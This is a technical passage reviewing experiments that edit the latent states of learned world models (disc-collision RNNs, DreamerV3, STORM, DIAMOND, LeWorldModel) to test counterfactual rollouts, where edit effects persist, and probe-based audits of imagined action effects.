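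Each edit raises or lowers one velocity component of one disc by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264 and leaves the other seven variables unchanged. The model then runs for 12 steps of 0.25 time units each. After the largest edit, a disc that hits nothing ends up about 0.8 away from its original path. This is more than 1.5 times its diameter, so the edit can easily turn a collision into a miss.

Liu and Chen divided the test cases into two groups and scored them separately. In the first group, no contact occurs within the 12 steps, with or without the edit. In the second, the original path includes a contact and the edit changes what happens afterwards, whether or not it prevents the contact or changes its timing.

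### Checks before the small edit

Before trying a small edit, Liu and Chen ran three checks:

1. Let the model run from frame 7 without any edit.
2. Give the model the changed velocity through its normal input at frame 7, then let it run. This produces the native counterfactual state and shows whether the model can predict the changed situation at all.
3. Add the full latent difference to the original state, which, as noted earlier, reproduces the second run and so tests the editing software.

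In the first two checks, at least 92.2% of cases passed in every model and group, against a requirement of 80%.

To pass, a case had to stay within a limit on each of five errors:

- the error in the edited velocity at frame 7;
- the error in 13 derived quantities at frame 7, such as the distance between the discs;
- the average error in all eight variables over the next 12 steps;
- the largest error at frame 7 among the variables that the edit should leave alone;
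- the worst violation of the simulator's rules, such as discs that overlap or a step that doesn't follow from the one before.

All errors except rule violations are in units of each variable's typical spread. Coverage is the share of cases that pass all five. A model passed a group if its coverage was at least 0.80, its median errors were within the limits, and the controls behaved as required. The method passed if at least two of three models passed both groups.

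### Finding a small edit

Since the full difference requires the changed situation as input, Liu and Chen wanted an edit that they could compute from the current situation and the requested change. Their method has four steps:

1. For 1,024 cases set aside for fitting, subtract the original latent state from the native counterfactual state. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix $D$.
2. Factor the matrix by singular value decomposition, $D = L\Sigma V^\top$, and keep the first $r$ columns of $V$ as $U_r$. Among all sets of $r$ directions, these capture the most of the differences' total squared length. The number $r$ is called the rank of the edit.
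3. Compute each case's coefficients along these directions, $c_i = U_r^\top \Delta z_i$. Fit a linear map that predicts them from 12 numbers: the requested change in each of the four velocity components and the eight true variables of the scene.
4. For a new case, put the same 12 numbers, standardised, into a vector $x$ and make the edit

$$z^* = z + U_r\,(W^\top x + b).$$

Native counterfactual states are used only for fitting. The fitting never uses the correct prediction after an edit, which is also true of the inverse map for Othello.

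Because the map is linear, a requested change of velocity adds the same vector to the edit wherever the discs are, though the current scene can add a separate offset. If such a simple map works, the model probably encodes a change of velocity in much the same way across the tested scenes.

Liu and Chen tried ranks 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32 on three development models, and rank 4 was the smallest to pass. It was again the smallest when they repeated the search with ideal coefficients, taken from each test case's native counterfactual state. Ranks 1 and 2 therefore failed because they had too few directions, not because the map produced poor coefficients.

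Four directions out of 192 is a less surprising result given the architecture. At frame 7, the model updates its memories before it takes in the new observation, so the original and counterfactual runs, which share the same history, still have identical memories. The two states can differ only in the 16 observation-dependent numbers of the edited disc, so all the differences in $D$ lie within 32 of the 192 coordinates. The edits also cover only four velocity components, two for each disc, and a linear encoding with one direction per component would need exactly four directions. The study didn't test rank 3.

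### Results on newly trained models

Liu and Chen then fixed the rank and every other setting and trained three more models from new random starting points. They fitted new directions and a new map for each model, since separately trained models don't share coordinates. Each group contained 256 test cases per model.

| New model | Coverage without contact | Coverage with contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.914 |
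| 2 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| 3 | 0.711 | 0.973 |

The first two models passed in both groups, which met the requirement. The third failed only on coverage in the contact-free group, and its median errors were within the limits. Although this group was easier, its limit on rollout error was 0.287, about half the 0.551 allowed with contact.

Making no edit, editing the other disc and editing at the wrong time all gave the results expected of these controls. Random changes of the same size didn't pass in any of the three models.

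The comparison with no edit is particularly important because the limits are loose. In the contact-free group, the edited velocity could be wrong by 0.14 to 0.16, depending on the component, and still pass. That margin is larger than either of the two smaller edits. A model that did not apply a requested change of 0.132 but was otherwise perfect would have a rollout error of about 0.2, which is below the limit. It would reliably fail only on the largest edit, where its error would be at least 0.34. A coverage of 0.867 therefore doesn't mean that 87% of the rollouts followed the counterfactual closely. The test could still detect some failures, since it rejected ranks 1 and 2.

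### Other times and two changes at once

Two of the three models also passed at every frame from 5 to 9 when Liu and Chen fitted a separate edit at each one. The same was true when they reused the directions and map from frame 7 unchanged at the other four frames. The model had gone zero to four frames without observations before these edits, so its encoding of velocity doesn't seem to depend much on the length of the gap. However, its training included edited trajectories at all five frames, so the result is weak evidence about other times.

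A harder test changed both velocity components of one disc. The directions and the map still came only from edits to single components. Since the map is linear apart from a constant, its coefficients for the double edit are

$$c_{xy} = c_x + c_y - c_0,$$

where $c_x$ and $c_y$ are the coefficients for the two single edits and $c_0$ is the map's output when the requested change is zero.

Liu and Chen ran this test on two sets of three models. Both sets had trained on trajectories with single edits, and one set had also trained on trajectories with double edits. The table gives the median coverage on 101 new cases per model.

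| Edited trajectories in training | Changed input | Four directions, ideal coefficients | Four directions, fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single edits | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.901 |
| Single and double edits | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.980 |

The 0.901 is more impressive because double edits were new to both the model and the map. Coverage fell by about 0.03 when the edit was limited to four directions, and by another 0.04 when the map had to predict the coefficients. One control applied an equally large change to the same disc in the wrong direction, for example by swapping the horizontal and vertical amounts. None of the controls reproduced the intended effect.

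The double edits were no larger overall than the single edits, so they tested new combinations of changes but not larger ones. Liu and Chen make no claim about editing both discs at once.

As in the experiments with planted pathways, closeness in latent space was a poor guide to whether an edit worked. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (opposite), the median distance between the fitted and ideal edits was 0.631 in the models trained only on single edits and 0.770 in the other models. Yet the other models had more accurate rollouts, with errors of 0.125 compared with 0.157.

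### What training on edited trajectories changes

In an edited trajectory, a disc changes velocity without hitting anything, which is unusual. To find out how much training on such events matters, Liu and Chen compared three training sets of equal size. The first contained only ordinary trajectories. The second was half ordinary and half single edits, and the third was half ordinary, a quarter single edits and a quarter double edits. They trained three models on each set.

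In the next table, the models received double edits through their normal input, so the results show what they could predict without edits to their latent states.

| Training | Coverage | Error at the last step | Additivity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trajectories only | 0.881 | 0.179 | 0.858 |
| With single edits | 0.957 | 0.130 | 0.624 |
| With single and double edits | 0.961 | 0.050 | 0.495 |

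Models trained without edited trajectories still passed 88% of the cases. Training on edits mainly made rollouts more accurate. The largest gain came from training on the same kind of change used in the test, so it isn't clear how much of that gain would carry over to other counterfactuals.

The additivity error measures whether the latent response to a double edit equals the sum of the responses to the two single edits. With $\Delta_x$, $\Delta_y$ and $\Delta_{xy}$ for these responses, after a rescaling that gives ordinary states equal variance in every direction, it is

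$$E_{\text{add}} = \frac{2\,\lVert \Delta_{xy} - (\Delta_x + \Delta_y)\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{xy}\rVert + \lVert \Delta_x + \Delta_y\rVert}.$$

A value of 0 means the responses add exactly. If the double response and the sum had the same length, an error of 0.858 would correspond to an angle of 51 degrees between them, and 0.495 to 29 degrees. Even the best set of models was only roughly additive.

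Liu and Chen also started the models from the sum of the two single responses and let them run. After 12 steps, the distances from the correct latent state were 0.293, 0.229 and 0.218 for the three training sets, so the sets differed much less on this measure. Some models went against the trend in additivity. With three models per set, the evidence that training on edits makes latent states more additive is suggestive at best.

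Liu and Chen didn't try the four-direction edit on the models trained only on ordinary trajectories. Most world models also learn from recordings in which nobody has changed an object's velocity by hand, so the study doesn't show whether a small edit would work in them.

### An entry point, not a four-variable state

The four numbers changed by the edit can't fully describe the discs' motion, because the future of two discs depends on eight variables. The edit's effect also spreads from those four directions into the other 188. Liu and Chen fitted a linear approximation to one step of the model's dynamics and found that only 1.6–2.8% of the response to a change in the four directions remained within them.

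The change made by an edit can turn away from its original direction as the state evolves, but one direction can still describe all of it. Suppose the state of a single disc is its position and velocity, $(p, v)$, and we raise the velocity by 1, which changes the state by $(0, 1)$. After 12 time steps of 0.25, the disc is also 3 units further along than in the unedited run, so the two states differ by $(3, 1)$. Only a tenth of the squared length of this difference is along the velocity axis.

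The same two researchers tested whether this happens in the network. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, computed the Jacobian $J_k$ at each step of the unedited run, which is the matrix that shows how a tiny change in one latent state affects the next. Multiplying these matrices carries the four original directions forward:

$$U_{4,k} = J_{k-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\, U_4.$$

They then measured how much of the difference between the edited and unedited runs lay in the original directions and how much in the transported ones.

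| Share of the squared difference | After 1 step | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| In the original four directions | 0.8–13.7% | 1.4–10.6% |
| In the transported four directions | 86.9–97.4% | 87.8–98.3% |

For comparison, four random directions out of 192 would capture about 2% of an arbitrary change on average. After one step, therefore, almost none of the edit remains in its original directions, whereas 94% would remain in the single-disc example. The architecture probably explains this rapid shift. The edit first changes the numbers that depend on the observation, and at the next step the model passes the change into its memories and recomputes those numbers.

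A large share of the difference could still be irrelevant to the prediction, so Chen and Liu also tested its effect. They used the Jacobians to predict the difference at a later step, added this prediction to the unedited state, and ran the model from there. They then measured what share of the original edit's reduction in distance from the native counterfactual rollout was kept. The median share was between 0.74 and 1.03 across the 18 combinations of nine models and two groups of cases, and above 0.85 in all but one.

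A stricter version of the test also required the correct edit to beat three controls, including an edit to the wrong disc. Seven of ten models passed. Of the other three, one had already failed the basic prediction test, and two kept most of the improvement, but the correct edit didn't beat the controls clearly enough.

The pattern also appeared in three LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, with about as many parameters but no separate compartments for the discs. The transported directions captured 94–99.7% of the difference. But the LSTMs needed six directions, as none of the development models passed with four. The number of directions evidently depends on the network as well as on the physics. Chen and Liu also took the coefficients from the native counterfactual state instead of predicting them, so they haven't shown that anyone could make the edit in an LSTM without first giving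 it the changed situation.

Linear approximations are less reliable for large edits. For changes a tenth as large as the edit, the Jacobian ranked the effects of 52 directions almost perfectly. For the full edit, a linear prediction of the next eight steps had an error equal to 19–42% of the true change when the discs did not touch and 62–116% when they did. An error above 100% is worse than predicting no change. Collisions are probably the reason, since a slight change of velocity can decide whether the discs touch, and no single matrix describes both outcomes. The edited rollout can still be accurate in such cases because it uses the model's nonlinear dynamics.

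An edited state that matches the native rollout may still respond differently from the native state to further changes. Chen and Liu compared the latent directions to which the next eight steps were most sensitive. The edit increased the overlap between these directions and those of the native counterfactual state in all three models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap rose by 0.08–0.10 in two models, but by less than 0.01 in the third.

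### Why the position edits failed

Liu and Chen also tried editing a disc's position instead of its velocity. They shifted one position coordinate by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 and reran the simulator from the new position. The edited rollouts met the accuracy requirement in all three development models at every size, but so did rollouts with no edit and rollouts with a random change of the same size. No model passed the test that compares the intended edit with an edit to the wrong disc.

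This is probably largely because an error in velocity carries the disc further from the correct path at every step, whereas an error in position stays the same until something collides. If the position test used the velocity test's rollout-error limit of 0.287, it would not detect a missing shift of 0.20 in a contact-free case, because the error would be only 0.10–0.13. The missing shift would have to be about 0.5, the diameter of a disc, to push the error over the limit.

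The failure is therefore weak evidence that position is hard to edit. Liu and Chen conclude only that these edits didn't meet their standard, not that the model lacks information about position or that no other edit could work. Without the controls, the same figures would have looked like success in all three models.

### How far the velocity result extends

This is some of the best evidence that a single edit to a recurrent model's state can be enough to produce a counterfactual rollout, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the input included each disc's velocity. A video model has to infer velocity from several frames, and its latent state may combine velocity with appearance or camera movement.

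The model also represents each disc with its own 16 numbers. Before the first step of the rollout, the edited disc's observation can affect only that disc's numbers, so the architecture prevents much of the entanglement that could spoil an edit. The LSTM doesn't separate the discs this way, but its test began with coefficients from the native counterfactual state.

The map also has the advantage of receiving the true positions and velocities from the simulator. The model's decoder could estimate them, but Liu and Chen didn't test how much errors in those estimates would degrade the edit. A simulator also has to provide the changed observations used to compute the 1,024 latent differences, and the fitting has to be repeated for every newly trained model.

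Persistence is a separate question in models that work from images, and *RolloutFaith* (2026) measures it in DreamerV3 and two other architectures. The disc experiments used only zero actions, so they don't show whether an edited state would still give correct predictions once an agent began to push the discs.

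## How edits travel through Dreamer and other visual world models

The latent state of an image-based world model has no labelled slots for positions and speeds, so researchers have to look for these quantities with probes. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS, which turns each frame of a video game into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. The game was Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks.

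Linear probes recovered the paddle's position with an $R^2$ above 0.99, the ball's horizontal position with 0.85, and its vertical position with 0.58. Zhang then shifted the latent state along each probe's weights, $h' = h + \alpha \hat w$, and measured the KL divergence between the old and new token probabilities. The divergence grew with the size of the shift, with a correlation of 0.97 for all three variables.

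Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. The pushes do change the prediction, but the KL divergence measures only the size of the change. It could be equally large if the ball moved to the intended place, moved the opposite way or turned into noise. Zhang didn't compare the new predictions with what Breakout would show after the same change, and didn't test pushes in random directions.

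Almost any direction could give a correlation of about 0.97. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the push $\alpha$, and for evenly spaced pushes from zero, $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ have a correlation of $\sqrt{15/16} \approx 0.97$. The effects were also small, with a divergence at $\alpha = 40$ of 0.033 for the paddle and about 0.002 for the ball. A divergence of 0.002 can shift at most about 3% of the probability to other tokens on average, which may be too little to move the ball in most predicted frames.

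### One correction, then eight steps alone

*RolloutFaith*, published in September 2026, tests whether a single edit still improves the prediction after the editing stops. It covers the world models DreamerV3, STORM and DIAMOND on Cartpole, the survival game Crafter and the platform game CoinRun. DreamerV3 is an RSSM that samples categorical latents. STORM also samples categorical latents, but uses a transformer to keep track of the past. DIAMOND generates each frame by diffusion from the last four frames.

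Each test has four steps:

1. Give the model some real frames (4 for DIAMOND, 8 for STORM and 64 for DreamerV3).
2. Let it predict four frames on its own, so that errors build up.
3. Edit its internal activations while it produces the next frame.
4. Let it run for eight more steps without edits or observations.

A second rollout skips the edit but uses the same actions and random noise. The score $q$ runs from 0 to 100 and measures the overlap between the predicted and real outlines in Cartpole, the accuracy of the map tiles in Crafter, and the accuracy of the terrain in CoinRun. With step 0 for the edited frame, the two main results are

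$$\text{immediate gain} = q_{\text{edit}}(0) - q_{\text{base}}(0), \qquad \text{sustained gain} = \frac18\sum_{k=1}^{8}\bigl(q_{\text{edit}}(k) - q_{\text{base}}(k)\bigr).$$

An edit has a lasting benefit if its sustained gain is positive, which only requires the edited rollout to be better than the unedited one. In one CoinRun example with STORM, an edit raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% in the unedited rollout.

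The score compares both rollouts with the recorded future. These edits correct a model that has drifted from what really happened, rather than test what would have happened otherwise. A positive result therefore shows that information written into the latent state can last and remain useful. For a counterfactual edit to work, the model must also predict correctly from a situation that never occurred.

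The researchers had first planned to use Breakout, but over the eight steps their detector found the ball in 86.4% of DIAMOND's frames, 5.1% of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's 1,992. The STORM model came from an interrupted training run. If a model's rollouts show no ball, researchers can't use its images to tell where the ball would have gone, however good the edit is.

### Copied and learned corrections

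To find out how much an edit could achieve, *RolloutFaith* uses Reference Activation Patching, which copies in the activations that the model computes from real observations. In DreamerV3, the patch replaces the prior's logits, the unnormalised log-probabilities from which the model draws $z_t$, with posterior logits that take the real image into account, and leaves the memory $h_t$ unchanged. This is close to showing the model one real image in the middle of a rollout. The patch in STORM works the same way and preserves the transformer's history. In DIAMOND, it replaces the activations in the last block of the image-generating network.

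Ten other editors computed the correction from the model's current activations and a description of what the frame should show. They included probe directions, a version of DAS, a method that follows the activation manifold, the low-rank map from the collision study, and LoReFT, which learns a small subspace of the activations and how to change the state within it. The table gives gains in points, with the best of the ten editors in the last column.

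| Model | Task | Patch, edited frame | Patch, next 8 frames | Best learned edit, next 8 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM | Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
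| STORM | Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The patch produced a lasting gain in all nine cases, although in six of them it was smaller than the immediate gain. DreamerV3 gained least, probably in part because its unedited predictions had fewer errors to correct. On the CoinRun levels used for development, their terrain accuracy was already 94%, compared with 82% for DIAMOND.

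Most of the learned edits had little effect, and many of their gains were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The editors had only 15 to 36 training examples per task, compared with 1,024 for the map in the collision study. Of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, 68 did worse on new episodes than in validation, and 25 went from helping to harming. The results are therefore poor evidence about what such editors could do with more data.

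The researchers rescaled the reference patch to match the size of each learned edit, to separate errors of size from errors of direction. On Crafter with DIAMOND, matching the patch to LoReFT's size cut its sustained gain from 10.76 to 0.48, so LoReFT's edits were too small to achieve much even in the reference patch's direction. With STORM, the rescaled patch still gained 3.43 points while LoReFT lost 1.07, so LoReFT's edits were large enough but in the wrong direction. Random edits of matching size had little effect.

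Zhang's probes suggest a further difficulty with DIAMOND. On Breakout, a linear probe on one of its late layers predicted the ball's horizontal position worse than a constant guess, with an $R^2$ of −0.27, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.91. *RolloutFaith* edits DIAMOND near the end of the same network, where shifting activations along a straight line may be a poor way to move an object. The pattern was much weaker on Pong, so it may not apply to every task.

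### When an edit ignores the request

Cartpole with DreamerV3 is the only case in which learned edits beat the reference patch over the next eight frames, and LoReFT did so by the widest margin. But in another control, the researchers asked the editors to keep the frame exactly as the model had predicted it, and LoReFT's sustained gain was 3.22 points, the same as with the real request. This makes LoReFT's result much less promising for counterfactuals.

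The edit evidently improved the rollout without depending on what the frame should show. LoReFT probably learned a nearly fixed correction for a systematic error in the model. This correction is useful for prediction, but it can't produce counterfactuals because it stays nearly the same whatever change is requested.

Some probe edits did depend on the request. On Crafter with STORM, the best one gained 2.06 points with the real request and 0.31 with the request for no change. On CoinRun with DIAMOND, the same two requests produced a gain of 2.25 and a loss of 1.11.

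Another version, Delayed LoReFT, was trained to improve the four frames after the edit instead of the edited frame. Its sustained gain was higher than ordinary LoReFT's in five of nine cases. The largest improvement was on Cartpole with DIAMOND, from 0.32 to 3.24, but here too requesting no change gave the same gain. Training on later frames rewards any change that makes the rollout more accurate, including a general repair of the model. For counterfactual edits, the training examples would need to include different changes to the same situation, so that a fixed correction couldn't fit them all.

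### Where the effect is stored

To find out how an edit persists, *RolloutFaith* puts back one part of the state after the edit and lets the rollout continue. In DreamerV3, the experiment runs as follows:

1. At step 0, the edit changes the logits, and the model draws an edited $z_0^*$. The memory $h_0$ stays the same.
2. At step 1, the model computes its next memory, $h_1^* = f(h_0, z_0^*, a_0)$, and draws $z_1^*$ from the prior that this memory gives. Both parts of the state now differ from the unedited rollout.
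3. The researchers replace $z_1^*$ with the unedited $z_1$, or $h_1^*$ with the unedited $h_1$, or both.
4. Each version runs to step 24, and the result is its average gain over steps 9 to 24.

Restoring both parts reproduced the unedited rollout exactly, so no other part of the state carried the edit. The next table shows how restoring only one part changed the effect of the reference patch. For DIAMOND, which has no recurrent memory, the newest generated frame takes the place of $z$ and the three frames before it take the place of the memory.

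| Model | Task | Nothing restored | $z$ or newest frame restored | Memory or earlier frames restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 5.43 | 0.01 | 5.40 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 12.88 | −1.20 | 11.97 |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 1.78 | −1.24 | 1.56 |
| STORM | Crafter | 1.88 | 0.87 | 1.39 |
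| STORM | Cartpole | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 0.61 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

In DreamerV3, the edit enters through the sampled latent $z_1$, but its effect persists mainly through the memory $h_1$. On Cartpole, about 89% of the effect remained after $z_1$ was reset to its unedited value, but only 10% remained after $h_1$ was reset. Delayed LoReFT showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Its gain of 4.95 fell to 4.77 without the edited latent and to 0.28 without the edited memory.

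It may seem odd that restoring the memory removes the effect. The restored state combines an edited $z$ with an unedited $h$, which is just the combination that started the effect at step 0. A model with one number for each part shows how this can happen. Let

$$h_{t+1} = 0.9\,h_t + 0.1\,z_t,$$

and in a rollout let the prior simply set $z_t = h_t$. Raising $z_0$ by 1 raises $h_1$ by 0.1, and so $z_1$ by 0.1 as well. If we then restore $z_1$, the next memory is still 0.09 higher than without the edit. If we restore $h_1$ instead, it is only 0.01 higher. The first edited latent contained the whole change, while the second contains only as much as the memory kept.

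Restoring one part creates a pair $(h, z)$ that the model wouldn't normally form, so some of the lost gain could come from the mismatch. The researchers checked this on Cartpole by repeating the procedure after random edits of the same size. Restoring the memory then led to a loss of 0.15 points, compared with 1.10 after the reference patch, a statistically clear difference. They didn't run this control for DreamerV3 on the other two tasks, where the effects were also smaller.

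DIAMOND can store an edit only in its four frames of context. In this experiment, restoring the three earlier frames made little difference, even though they must include the edited frame itself, since the frames before it are identical in both rollouts. Restoring the frame generated just after the edit removed the whole benefit. On Cartpole, this second change gave a worse result than making no edit, perhaps because a pole that jumps between two positions in neighbouring frames appears to have the wrong speed.

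In STORM, both the latest sample and the transformer's history carry an edit's effect, and restoring either one removed about half of it on Cartpole. In the earlier Rayworld experiment, the unchanged history pulled the prediction back to the original path after a single-frame edit. Models with a frame window or a transformer keep old evidence that later steps can use again. An RSSM compresses its past into $h_t$, so when an edit reaches that memory, there is no separate record of the past to counteract it.

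### Readable in one place, carried in another

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested whether probes could recover a two-component task variable from six versions of DreamerV3's latent state. A version passed if the probes could read both components accurately. The posterior logits passed at all four training checkpoints, and the posterior probabilities passed at two. The sampled latent, its most likely value, the memory $h_t$, and the memory combined with the sample did not pass at any checkpoint.

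The logits can work when the sample doesn't because they preserve differences between small probabilities. Suppose a category has a probability of 0.001 after one image and 0.0001 after another. The log-probabilities differ by about 2.3, which a linear probe can easily use. The probabilities differ by less than 0.001, and a single draw will almost always miss the category in both cases. Averaging many draws only approximates the probabilities, and Vakalis found that even 1,024 samples didn't consistently match the exact logits.

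The memory has a different disadvantage. The model computes $h_t$ before it takes in the image at time $t$, so anything new in that image can appear in the posterior but not in the memory. Vakalis measured what the state reveals about the present, whereas the restoration experiment measured what affects frames 9 to 24 steps later. By then, whatever the model kept from the edit has passed through the memory many times.

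A failed probe also doesn't show that the memory lacks the variable. The memory may encode it too nonlinearly for the probe to read, or too imprecisely to reach the required accuracy, and still pass on enough information to improve later predictions by a point or two. This is the reverse of the cases in which a probe could read information that the network didn't use. Vakalis didn't test how the information in the logits travels through a DreamerV3 rollout.

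An edit to the logits affects the rollout only if it changes the sample, because $f$ and the decoder receive only the sample. Suppose a latent variable has two categories, and an edit changes their probabilities from 60% and 40% to 70% and 30%. If the original and edited rollouts use the same noise, the draw changes only one time in ten. If no variable's draw changes, the two rollouts are identical, even though a probe on the logits would indicate a successful edit.

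### Choosing which part to edit

These results favour including $h_t$ in an edit whose effect is meant to last. In the model with two numbers, raising $z$ alone by 1 has a lasting effect of 0.1, raising $h$ alone has one of 0.9, and raising both preserves the full change. The real memory is nonlinear and may respond much more strongly to a new sample, so the figure of 0.1 doesn't apply to it. On Cartpole, for example, the patch helped more over the next eight frames than in the edited frame. *RolloutFaith* recommends editing the parts that carry corrections forward, but it tests only edits to DreamerV3's logits.

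Editing $z$ alone acts like a surprising observation, which the model has learned to handle. During training, the posterior often differs from what the model predicted from its memory, and the model learns to update the memory accordingly. But after an edit, it may update the memory in a way the researcher didn't intend. If the edit places a cart further to the right, the model may treat the jump as movement and predict that the cart will continue to the right. The edit has then changed the cart's speed as well as its position, though the researcher wanted to change only the position.

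The opposite mismatch, changing $h_t$ but leaving the old $z_t$, can undo an edit because the old $z_t$ acts as fresh evidence for the original situation in the next update. In the middle of a rollout, the simplest remedy is to redraw $z_t$ from the prior given the edited $h_t$, using the original noise. Straight after a real observation, resampling from the prior would discard the information the image had added, so it is better to supply an edited image and draw $z_t$ from the posterior given that image and the edited $h_t$.

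One can check how well an edited pair fits together by computing the probability that the prior gives to the sample. DreamerV3 draws its latent variables independently once $h$ is fixed, so

$$\log p(z \mid h) = \sum_i \log p_i(z_i \mid h).$$

If the value is far below those of ordinary observed states, $z$ is unusually improbable given $h$. A normal value doesn't show that the edit is correct, since $h$ and $z$ can be consistent with each other and still represent the wrong situation.

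Finding the right change to $h$ is harder because the memory was one of the places where Vakalis's probes failed. A researcher with a simulator could show the model several frames of both the original and the changed situation, giving the memory time to absorb the change, and then subtract one memory from the other, much as the collision study did with its latent states. *RolloutFaith* and Vakalis's study don't test this, so for DreamerV3 it remains a proposal.

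### Generated starting points in Mind Dreamer

Dreamer agents normally practise in imagined rollouts that start from situations they have observed. *Mind Dreamer* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a generator that turns an observed latent state and random noise into a new starting state $s'$. The generator learns to produce states that could lead to high rewards or that the model is uncertain about. This edit is much freer than moving one object, because the generator can change anything in the state.

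Two penalties discourage it from inventing states that make no sense to the model:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mf}} = H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid s', a)\bigr) + D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\mathrm{Enc}(\mathrm{Dec}(s')) \,\|\, s'\bigr].$$

Two penalties are used to train the generator. The first is the entropy of the predicted next state, which is high when the model's prediction is uncertain. The second measures how much the state changes from the original when the model decodes $s'$ into an image and encodes that image again. Neither penalty is used as a test to reject individual states.

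Across 20 simulated control tasks, the agent reached an average return of 831, compared with 780 for DreamerV3, and learned about 1.67 times as fast. It did worse on some tasks, including a robot arm task where it scored 749 to DreamerV3's 926. When Xu and colleagues removed the penalties, the agent did not beat DreamerV3, so some constraint on generated states is important, at least for training an agent.

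Neither penalty measures counterfactual fidelity, and Xu and colleagues don't compare the imagined rollouts with what the environment would do from the generated states. A model's predictions can have low entropy and still be wrong. High entropy can also be appropriate, for instance when predicting which way a balanced pole will fall, but the first penalty would still apply to that state.

The second penalty could serve as a check on ordinary edits, since a state that isn't recovered after decoding and re-encoding is suspicious. But a single image can't fully test the memory. Two states may decode to the same picture of a pendulum while their memories hold opposite velocities. In an RSSM, the encoder also needs $h$ to compute the posterior, so reusing the edited memory there could hide an error in it. Xu and colleagues report no separate check that $h$ and $z$ agree. Detecting a wrong velocity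 would require decoding several steps of the rollout and comparing the pendulum's motion with a simulator's.

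## Imagined outcomes of alternative actions

Unlike the experiments described so far, which changed the latent state and kept the actions fixed, planners vary the actions and leave the latent state unedited. The planner that Maes and colleagues use for LeWorldModel starts from a real observation, predicts the outcomes of many action sequences, and searches for one whose final predicted embedding is close to that of a goal image.

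Changing the action tests the model's dynamics without editing the latent state, so a badly chosen edit can't explain a wrong prediction. A simulator can supply the reference outcome by running the same actions from the same situation. The results also matter for edits, because a rollout from even a perfectly edited state uses the same dynamics.

### Three gates

A wrong reading of an imagined outcome can have several causes. The latent state may not contain the variable, the probe may be too crude to detect what the action changed, or the dynamics may be wrong. Vakalis separates these causes with an audit that has three gates:

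1. **Capture:** a linear probe must be able to read the variable from latent states that the model forms from real observations.
2. **Real effects:** the simulator runs different actions from the same situation, and the model encodes the real endpoints. The probe must detect the differences that the actions made.
3. **Propagation:** the model predicts the endpoints itself, and the same probe reads the imagined effects. Vakalis compares their error with the error of predicting no effect and with the probe's error on the real endpoints.

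A case can pass the first gate and still fail the second. A probe accurate to within 1 unit works well when speeds range over 20 units, but it can't detect an action that changes the speed by 0.2 units. In one audit of three TD-MPC2 runs, every case failed at one of the first two gates, so the audit gave no result about the dynamics.

The table gives the $R^2$ at each gate for the three main tests. For effects, a score of 0 is no better than predicting that the actions make no difference.

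| Task and model | Variable in real states | Real effects | Imagined effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, three LeWorldModel checkpoints | 0.579–0.609 | 0.127–0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, five PreJEPA predictors | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger, three LeWorldModel runs | 0.539–0.555 | 0.733–0.789 | −0.869, 0.287, 0.367 |

### Large effects in the wrong direction

Cheetah is a simulated running animal, and the variable is the speed of its torso after five steps. All three LeWorldModel checkpoints passed the first two gates but failed the third badly. Their squared errors were 4.4 to 7.3 times that of predicting no effect, so predictions that did not depend on the choice of action would have been more accurate.

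The model still responded to the actions in broadly the right way. Across all its features, the imagined change had a cosine similarity of 0.85–0.89 with the real one. But the part of the change that the speed probe reads was nearly orthogonal to the real effect and 1.7–2.6 times too large. Speed is a single number, so "orthogonal" presumably means the imagined effects of different actions on speed were almost unrelated to the real ones.

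A latent state with two coordinates, posture and speed, can reproduce this pattern. Suppose two different pushes change it as follows:

| Push | Real change (posture, speed) | Imagined change (posture, speed) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | (4, 2) |
| B | (4, −1) | (4, 2) |

Taken together, the imagined changes have a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the real ones, because most of the change is in posture, which the model predicts correctly. The effects on speed are $(1, -1)$ in reality and $(2, 2)$ in the model. These vectors are orthogonal, and the imagined one has twice the magnitude. The squared error for speed is $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$, compared with 2 for predicting no effect, so $R^2 = 1 - 10/2 = -4$. A planner trying to slow the animal down would have no reason to choose push B, which does slow it, because the model predicts that push B increases speed.

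More generally, let $g$ be the length of the imagined list divided by the length of the real one, and $\theta$ the angle between them. Then

$$R^2 = 2g\cos\theta - g^2.$$

At a right angle, this equals $-g^2$, so lists that are 1.7–2.6 times too long should score between −2.9 and −6.8. The measured scores fall within this range.

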